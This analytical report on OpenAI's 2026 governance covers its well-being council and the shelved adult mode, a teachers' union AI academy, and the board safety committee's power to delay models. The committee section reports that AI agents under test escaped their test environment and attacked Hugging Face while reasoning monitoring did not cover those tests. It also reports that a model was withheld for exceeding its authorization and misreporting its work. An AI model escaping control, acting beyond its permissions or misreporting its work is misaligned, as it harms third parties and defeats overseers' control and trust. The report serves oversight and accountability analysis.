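By June 2026 OpenAI's page listed six council members, two fewer than at the start. Andrew Przybylski, a professor of human behaviour and technology, was among those no longer listed. OpenAI has not publicly explained the change, and there is no evidence linking it to adult content.

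In September OpenAI wrote that it "remains accountable for the choices we make", and it repeated the point in October. The statement made clear that the council could not block anything, though a company should accept responsibility for its own products, and blaming advisers for a bad decision would be worse. OpenAI promised regular check-ins and recurring meetings, but did not mention terms of office or any right for members to publish their advice.

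OpenAI's main example of the experts' influence was its parental controls. It had consulted individual members about which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress, and it said their feedback changed the tone of those messages. The tone could matter a great deal to a frightened parent, but OpenAI already wanted to build the controls and was asking how to do it well. Erotic conversations were a harder test of the members' influence because they thought OpenAI should not offer them as planned.

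### Altman's promise

On the day OpenAI named the council, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer "erotica for verified adults" in December. He said OpenAI had made the chatbot restrictive to protect people with mental health problems, but that the restrictions made it less useful and enjoyable for many others (404 Media, *ChatGPT's Hail Mary*). When people criticised the plan, he replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*, Fortune).

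The argument for treating adults like adults is serious. Erotic fiction is legal and popular, and an adult who wants to write some with a chatbot isn't necessarily lonely or unwell. OpenAI also had a commercial motive. Altman had suggested that erotic content would increase growth and revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*.

Altman's post came hours after OpenAI introduced the council, and it surprised OpenAI employees. The council had held its first formal session the previous week. OpenAI has not said whether it raised the erotica plan there, so it is unclear whether the members had any chance to comment before Altman made a public promise.

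### The January meeting

OpenAI missed the December date. Altman had declared a "code red" that month and told teams to focus on the core of ChatGPT until the first quarter of 2026, according to Shrivastava's *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again*. The company rescheduled the launch of what it called "adult mode" for that quarter.

A Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, gives the fullest account of what happened next. The council's members had already expressed strong reservations when they met OpenAI's representatives in January for an update and were told the company was going ahead with adult content. The members were furious, and all objected.

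Council members worried mainly that users might become emotionally dependent on a chatbot that offered sexual intimacy, and that children might find ways into the adult conversations. One member referred to people who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, and said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

This account comes from unnamed people familiar with the matter, and the council has not published its advice. The Decoder wrote that the members "voted" against the plan, but the Journal described only a unanimous objection at a meeting. A formal vote would not have bound OpenAI either, but it would have left a clearer record of what the members opposed and whether any would have accepted adult mode with better safeguards.

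OpenAI's staff shared many of these concerns. Internal documents listed compulsive use, emotional over-reliance, a drift towards more extreme material and the loss of offline relationships as possible harms. Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president of product policy, also opposed the plan. OpenAI later dismissed her, citing an allegation of sex discrimination, and said her opposition was not the reason. Thubron reports in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* that she denies the allegation.

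OpenAI did set some limits. It planned to allow erotic text, which a spokeswoman described as smut rather than pornography, but to keep blocking erotic images, voice and video. It also trained its models not to encourage exclusive relationships with users, and planned to monitor adult mode's long-term effects. The limits addressed some of the council's concerns, but monitoring would mostly detect emotional dependence after it had begun.

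### From a delay to an indefinite hold

In early March 2026 OpenAI postponed adult mode again. A spokesperson told Axios the company wanted to work on things that mattered to more users, such as intelligence and personality, and that "getting the experience right will take more time" (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT*). The statement did not mention the council. OpenAI still intended to release the feature.

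Later that month the Journal reported the January confrontation. On 26 March OpenAI confirmed to the Financial Times that it had put the plan on hold indefinitely. It said it wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment before deciding on a product, according to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), an AFP report. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* noted that people inside the company had also discussed abandoning the project altogether.

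The hold was still in place in September 2026, when Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the project had no launch date and that ChatGPT's restrictions on erotic content still applied. There is no public sign that OpenAI has revived the plan since then, but the company has not ruled it out. It also has not published results from the research that was supposed to inform its decision.

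### Whether the council stopped it

The council comes closer to passing the four-part test for constraint than the nonprofit commission did. Its members objected at least two months before the hold. OpenAI clearly wanted to go ahead, since Altman had publicly promised the feature and the company's representatives told the council they were proceeding despite its concerns. OpenAI then moved towards the members' position.

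The difficulty is the fourth part, because several other pressures could explain the decision.

The age checks were a serious practical problem. OpenAI estimates whether people are over 18 from their behaviour in ChatGPT, and at one point its system classified about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so if that rate applied to all of them, about 12 million could have entered erotic conversations. OpenAI said the system performed about as well as others in the industry and would never be foolproof. The system also mistook some adults for teenagers. A stricter one would probably catch more minors but shut out more of the adults the feature was meant for.

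Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* reported that OpenAI also had difficulty training the models. It had trained them to avoid erotic material and now needed them to produce some of it while still refusing scenes of abuse or non-consensual sex. These problems would have been a good reason to delay the launch even if every council member had supported it.

The problems with the age check are a less convincing explanation for the indefinite hold. If OpenAI had only needed a better check, it could have set a new date or waited until the check improved. Instead, it said it needed to study emotional attachment, which was close to the council's first objection. This is the best evidence that the council's advice mattered, but employees had raised the same concern in internal documents, and managers may have listened to them instead.

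Investors had a different objection, that the feature would bring in too little money to justify the damage it might do to OpenAI's reputation. Musk's xAI had recently suffered such damage when users of its chatbot, Grok, generated sexual images of real people, including children. OpenAI was also cutting products outside its main business, and in the same week it announced that it was closing its video app, Sora. The council's objections suggested that adult mode was harmful, while the investors' doubts and the new strategy suggested that OpenAI would lose little by dropping it.

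Lawsuits and regulators had increased the legal risk of mistakes. Families had sued OpenAI over deaths and other harm to teenagers, and the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating how chatbots affected children. No regulator is known to have ordered OpenAI to halt adult mode. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*. The hold on adult mode had begun seven months earlier, so the suit cannot explain it, but it may make OpenAI less willing to revive the feature.

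The effect of the press is harder to separate from that of the council. OpenAI rejected the members' advice in private in January, and changed course soon after the public learned about it in March. Axon, similarly, paused its Taser drone only when most of its ethics board resigned, though OpenAI's advisers didn't need to resign for their objections to become news. Once the objections were public, OpenAI would have had to explain why it was ignoring its own experts on suicide and children if it went ahead with the launch.

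The reporting may have turned advice that OpenAI could ignore into a problem for its reputation. But OpenAI had postponed the launch before the Journal's article appeared, and the Financial Times attributed the pushback to employees and investors. No published document or named executive has connected the hold to the council or the article.

The council probably contributed to the hold, but the evidence does not show that OpenAI would have launched adult mode without it. The council's advice was not enough by itself in January, when the members were unanimous and the company told them it would proceed. They also had no way to make OpenAI publish its research or consult them before lifting the hold.

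### What the teachers' union received

Labour unions have mostly worked with AI companies through partnerships and contracts rather than board seats. The largest such arrangement for teachers began in July 2025, when the American Federation of Teachers announced a National Academy for AI Instruction with OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. Its New York City affiliate, the United Federation of Teachers, was also a partner.

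The companies pledged about $23 million. Microsoft was to give $12.5 million over five years, and OpenAI $8 million in cash and $2 million in technical help. Anthropic committed $500,000 for the first year. The union planned to use the money to train 400,000 teachers over five years, about a tenth of the US teaching workforce. That is less than $60 per teacher, so the academy could introduce many people to AI but not pay for much individual teaching.

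Randi Weingarten, the union's president, argued that educators had to make sure AI served students and society. Running the academy gives the union influence over what teachers learn, including when not to use a chatbot. It also lets AI companies hear from people who know how a product works in a classroom. But the announced terms did not give the union a vote on product releases or a right to insist on changes, so a developer can ignore a teacher who thinks its tool is bad for her pupils.

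The money creates a risk for the union as well. Teachers trained with a company's products may bring them into their schools, which would make the academy good marketing for its donors. The union might also hesitate to criticise companies that pay for a popular benefit. Neither risk means the training is bad, and teachers whose schools have already bought AI tools need to learn about them.

In December 2023 the Communications Workers of America reached a deal on the use of AI that covers game testers at ZeniMax, a video-game company owned by Microsoft. ZeniMax must notify the union when its use of AI may affect members' work, and must bargain over the effects if the union asks. The testers cannot veto the technology, but they can require the company to negotiate, which OpenAI's well-being council cannot do.

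Teachers could seek similar terms, though mostly from the school districts that employ them rather than from OpenAI. A union contract could require a district to give notice and negotiate before it brought an AI tool into classrooms. If enough districts agreed, developers would have a commercial reason to take teachers' objections seriously, even without giving the union a seat.

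## 2026: OpenAI's safety committee and its power to delay models

The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can hold back a model, whereas OpenAI's well-being council could object to adult mode but not stop it. The committee's oversight was seriously tested in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The public knows very little about what the committee did.

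### From advice to a veto

OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, as it began training its next model. Carrier Management (2024) reported that four directors led the committee, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and that its job was to make recommendations to the full board. Altman was therefore helping to review his own company's safety decisions, and the committee could only advise.

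Zico Kolter joined the board and the committee that August. OpenAI (2024) describes him as a Carnegie Mellon University professor who works on AI safety and automated testing of model robustness. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that the committee would become an independent arm of the board with authority to delay launches (Peters, *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board*). Kolter became chair, with Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman as members. Altman left the committee, and Paul Christiano joined it two years later.

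The committee could therefore already delay models before the restructuring. The October 2025 agreements turned OpenAI's voluntary arrangement into promises to two states.

### What the committee sees and what it can require

California's memorandum bases its description of the committee's job on the nonprofit board's written decision of 15 September 2024. The committee oversees and reviews safety practices "with respect to model development and deployment". On this wording, the committee may examine how OpenAI trains and tests a model as well as whether the model is ready for customers. Oversight of training and testing matters because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company uses it.

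The committee's power to make OpenAI act is clearest for releases. It can require "mitigation measures", such as better safeguards or a halt to the release. An order to stop an internal test would presumably count too, but outsiders cannot check this because OpenAI has published neither the full 2024 decision nor the contract that contains the committee's approval right. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to release the 2024 decision and to say whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's Pentagon contract. The Pentagon contract could be a safety matter or an ordinary sale, depending on how OpenAI interprets its rules.

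Committee members must consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide a safety question. For example, if delaying a model by six weeks caused OpenAI to lose an important customer, they must not weigh the lost revenue on behalf of shareholders.

Kolter receives the same information as the Group's directors, but the committee relies on judgements that employees have already made. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for deciding when a model is safe to release, an internal Safety Advisory Group determines whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough.

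In May 2026 OpenAI published a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and European law. Under the framework, OpenAI presents material changes to the committee "for oversight", and its legal department manages the process. The wording does not require the committee's approval for these changes.

Not For Private Gain called these newer rules a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. They apply largely to models OpenAI has deployed externally, and they omit the framework's commitment to stop developing a model that reaches the most dangerous level. But they are the rules California can enforce under its AI safety law, SB 53, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The committee's authority therefore matters most in areas the law covers least, including the models OpenAI tests and uses internally.

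### The two delays

Testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI on 12 May 2026, Kolter described the committee's record. "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay", he said, according to the transcript that Not For Private Gain cited. He said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information before its final review of a model, and that waiting for the answer had delayed the release. He also said that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

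Informal delays may matter as much as formal ones. Suppose OpenAI plans to release a model on 1 March, and the committee asks for the results of a test that will take two more weeks. The launch moves to mid-March without a vote or a veto. A list of the committee's formal decisions would not include this delay.

Kolter's testimony is good evidence that the committee acted before the releases and that at least some of them were delayed, which are the first and third points of the four-part test for constraint. The second point is also likely, since companies usually want to launch on the dates they schedule. But Not For Private Gain could not find out when the committee had intervened or why. Without the dates, it is impossible to tell whether a bug, a shortage of computing power or something else would have delayed the same models anyway.

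The lack of resistance could mean that managers accepted the committee's authority even when it cost them money, or that the committee asked only for delays they could easily tolerate. Kolter had some reason to present the committee favourably, because Musk was accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. But he was under oath and Musk's lawyers had good reason to challenge him, so his account is more reliable than an advisory board's claim of influence in a press statement.

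### The Foundation's eleven directors

The committee belongs to a board whose members come mainly from business. The table lists the directors after Christiano's appointment in September 2026 and the commercial ties that Not For Private Gain had identified shortly before.

| Director | Background | Commercial tie | Boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Software executive | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots using OpenAI's models | Both |
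| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive | Has investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers | Both |
| Adam D'Angelo | Software executive | Runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer | Both |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Doctor and former head of the Gates Foundation | None listed | Both |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired US Army general | None listed | Both |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Infrastructure investor | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion AI data-centre fund | Both |
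| Nicole Seligman | Lawyer and former Sony executive | None listed | Both |
| David Vélez | Founder and head of Nubank | Nubank is an OpenAI customer | Both |
| Robin Vince | Head of BNY | BNY is an OpenAI customer | Both |
| Zico Kolter | Computer science professor | None listed | Foundation only |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher and government adviser | Joined after the assessment | Foundation only |

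None of the eleven directors built a career in a union, a civil rights group or a community organization. Desmond-Hellmann has experience in large-scale philanthropy. Kolter, who comes from a university, and Christiano, who founded a nonprofit research organization, hold civil-society seats in the broad sense. They are also the two directors without a vote at the Group.

OpenAI announced the appointments of Vélez and Vince on 21 July 2026, the same day it disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, saw the appointments as the clearest sign in OpenAI's governance that it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Taylor said the two men's experience would matter "as OpenAI serves more businesses and people around the world". Bank executives know about regulation and managing risk, which could be useful to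 a charity supervising a dangerous technology. But both men joined the Foundation's board and the business's board at the same time, so their appointments did not make the Foundation more separate from the business.

Christiano's appointment on 9 September did more to separate the Foundation's board from the Group's. He led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on making AI systems act as people intend, and helped develop the technique of training models on human feedback. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation described him as a non-voting observer on the Group's. The Foundation made the appointment, so its description is the better evidence. If he had a vote at the Group, he would not count as the second nonprofit-only director that the restructuring agreements required.

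The memorandum had promised that "at least one current" Foundation director, besides the committee's chair, would serve only on the Foundation's board. This could mean that a director serving on both boards would leave the Group's. OpenAI instead added a new director. When the restructuring closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the Group's board. By September 2026, nine of eleven did, which was a smaller proportion but two more people.

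In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that there was a meaningful risk of catastrophically losing control of AI "in the very near term", and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He also wrote that his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify. He kept his post as an adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he is to recuse himself from anything involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. OpenAI's committee therefore gained technical expertise that the government can no longer use in its own model evaluations.

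### What the committee did about Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

The committee's power to halt releases could not have prevented this, because the danger came from testing unreleased models. Someone would have had to question the tests themselves, and there were opportunities to do so. On 27 June, OpenAI employees connected suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". After an internal server crashed on 4 July, the company fixed the problem and resumed its cyber tests three days later. Its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning did not cover those tests, although OpenAI had publicly stressed that monitoring models it uses internally is important.

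All of this falls within the committee's job of overseeing safety practices in development. But Not For Private Gain, which assembled this chronology from OpenAI's statements and press reports, could not establish whether the committee knew about any of these decisions. If nobody told the committee, OpenAI needs a rule that sends such warnings to its members quickly, but better information alone would not have helped if the members knew and let the tests resume.

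OpenAI said in July that the committee would oversee the investigation. It published a technical report on 26 August, and two outside research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own findings the same day. In September, Not For Private Gain still could not say what the committee had done in response. That month, a reposted article on the Chinese portal 凤凰网, *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), reported that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents and that OpenAI had not answered questions about his position. The article is a weak source, but the committee's silence is consistent with the rest of the public record.

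OpenAI may have had good reasons to say little during an investigation, since details could help attackers or harm its legal position. But it could have disclosed when it first told the committee, and whether the committee ordered any changes, without publishing anything technical.

California's attorney general later blamed the attack on a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, the Los Angeles Times reported. OpenAI contests the suit. If a court accepts the allegation, the finding would also reflect badly on the committee, which was supposed to examine the company's practices.

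### The pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI slowed down several times after the attack. In August it paused some training and testing of Astra, its most advanced model, until the work could meet stricter security requirements. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it said in a November essay had put it at a real competitive disadvantage (Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*). Later in September it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

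No public evidence shows that the committee ordered or requested any of these. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra by saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and for telling users what work it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for a "seemingly unilateral" choice but argued that a private company should not be the one deciding whether to release such a model.

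The committee may still have contributed. Its members could have asked for the test results that stopped the release, as Kolter said they had done with earlier models, or managers could have withdrawn the model because they expected the committee to refuse it. But employees who had seen bad results might have made the same decision without the committee. The case shows that OpenAI would give up a planned launch over safety, but not who persuaded it to do so.

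On 1 September, OpenAI announced that the original Astra had reached the "critical" level in cyber operations under its Preparedness Framework. The framework contained no specific safeguards for models at that level, because OpenAI had planned to write them before any model reached it. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI still had not updated the framework. OpenAI began deploying Astra that week. If the committee has the final say on releases, it presumably allowed this one, perhaps because it considered the safeguards OpenAI had devised for Astra good enough. The committee has not published its reasons.

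### Who checks the company's evidence

The committee's part-time members have no known staff of their own, and Taylor's testimony in the Musk trial gave little indication that the Foundation plans to hire any. Asked whether the Foundation had staff for AI safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and the Group "the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety". Although the Foundation is not a research laboratory, a committee of its board is responsible for checking the Group's safety work, and it cannot do that well if the Group supplies all the evidence.

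The committee also needs employees who are willing to report problems. By early October 2026 OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, who then wrote to the committee because it held "oversight responsibility for safety". Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation. They acknowledged that other versions of the events were circulating, and their letter gives one side of the dispute. But the committee had reason to look into the dispute, since it was overseeing the same investigation. There is no public evidence that the committee replied.

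Outside experts could reduce the committee's dependence on managers and employees. In September Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. In November the company announced that staff from four outside organizations would become "embedded assessors", on narrower terms. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts assessors from Apollo Research, one of the four, the assessors must involve the company before having a substantive conversation (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

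OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected the relationships to deepen. The assessors may well find problems that the company has missed. They would be more useful to the committee if they reported to it directly, but OpenAI is not known to have arranged this.

### Two outside assessments

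Two groups of critics reviewed OpenAI's first year under the restructuring agreements. Not For Private Gain published its assessment in early September 2026, just before Christiano's appointment. Tyler Whitmer, Vivian Dong and Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology wrote it with Nathan Calvin and Brian McGrail of Encode. They checked 20 commitments against company statements, news reports and trial testimony, and gave a verdict on each.

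| Verdict | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The committee's power to halt releases; the Foundation's power to appoint the Group's directors |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | The committee's approval right; Kolter's access to the Group's board meetings |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Considering only the mission on safety; giving the Foundation enough resources; having a majority of independent directors on the Group's board |
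| Uncertain | 1 | Conflict-of-interest policies and independent board committees |
| To be determined | 2 | A second nonprofit-only director; an annual public report |

The largest category is "presumed compliant", which mostly means that the authors had seen no sign of a breach. They could not confirm, for example, that the contract giving the committee its approval right was still in force. The evidence for the three possible breaches is also indirect. A serious accident suggests poor safety practices, but it doesn't prove that directors put shareholders' interests ahead of the mission, which the agreement forbids.

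The doubt about independent directors is partly a dispute over definitions. If independence means not being a manager, the Group meets the requirement, because Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI. But the agreement also rules out relationships that could compromise a director's judgement, and lets the Group's own board decide which ones do. According to the paper, six of the Foundation's ten directors at the time had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. All six also sit on the Group's board.

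OpenAI had subpoenaed both Encode and Calvin, and the authors had campaigned for stronger nonprofit control, so they were not neutral. Their assessment is still easy to check, because they name themselves and their sources. They also credit OpenAI for the committee's delays while criticizing its secrecy.

The *OpenAI Report Card* followed in October, written by critics who had told Attorney General Rob Bonta in May that the board structure lacked "sufficient safeguards to preserve independent oversight". It gave a short verdict on each area of OpenAI's duties, with links to news articles, court exhibits and the memorandum. It criticized the overlapping boards and alleged a pattern of self-dealing. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, held shares. According to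 the *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman also held stakes worth more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that did business with OpenAI.

These holdings matter for oversight, particularly in D'Angelo's case. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, still lists him as a member of the safety committee, and delaying a model could affect how much computing power OpenAI buys from its suppliers. The holdings don't prove that anyone chose a supplier for personal gain.

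Critics' claims that OpenAI removed safety from its mission and dismantled safety teams both need qualification. Fortune (2026) reported that the nonprofit's tax filing for 2024 left out the word "safely", which had appeared in the mission statement in every earlier filing. But the memorandum defines the mission by the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, not its tax return, and Not For Private Gain judged OpenAI compliant on keeping that mission unchanged. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*).

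The memorandum requires the Group to provide whatever staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. This is looser than the critics' claim that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff its safety committee properly. If the Foundation never asks for help with oversight, OpenAI could argue that the Group has done nothing wrong, though the Foundation's directors might still be failing in their own duty of care.

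OpenAI does not appear to have publicly answered either assessment. It has responded to some of the same concerns separately, by appointing Christiano, disputing the report about the preparedness team and publishing its findings on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI did not explain in any of these responses when the committee used its powers or what resources it has.

### The missing annual report

The Group could have answered such questions in its first annual report on its mission. No report had appeared when Not For Private Gain published its assessment, and there was still no public sign of one at the end of November 2026, a month after the restructuring's first anniversary. The memorandum requires reports "at least annually" but sets no date for the first, so OpenAI may dispute that the report is late.

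Not For Private Gain proposed eight subjects for the report. Several concern the committee: what counts as "safety and security", when it has delayed models, how it learns of incidents, and how much staff and money it gets. The proposal asked for specific figures on staff and money so that outsiders could compare them from year to year. It also asked OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contractual rights and the Foundation's control would survive a stock market listing. OpenAI's chief financial officer has told employees that the company will be public in 2027 or sooner.

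### The committee and the commission

OpenAI could leave the nonprofit commission's recommendations unanswered without breaking any promise, but if it released a model that the safety committee had ordered it to hold back, it would violate an agreement that California can enforce in court. The committee also has members who can examine a technical safety test and notice what is missing, whereas the commissioners had no clear experience in AI governance.

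The commission had a principal writer and someone to organize its community meetings, though its work lasted only three months. The committee's job is permanent and much more technical, but it has no publicly known dedicated staff. The commissioners also heard from more than 500 people, while unions and community groups have no known way to raise a concern with the committee and get an answer.

The committee's independence also depends on the rest of the Foundation's board. That board defined the committee's authority in 2024, and nine of its eleven members now also have duties to the business. Removing the committee's power to halt releases would break the agreement with California. But the board might be able to narrow other parts of the committee's role after notifying the state, and Kolter and Christiano do not have the votes to prevent that.

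Outsiders can compare the commission's published recommendations with what OpenAI did, but they have no such record for the committee. Its two formal requests for delays became known only because Kolter testified in a competitor's lawsuit, and outsiders still don't know which models it delayed or why.
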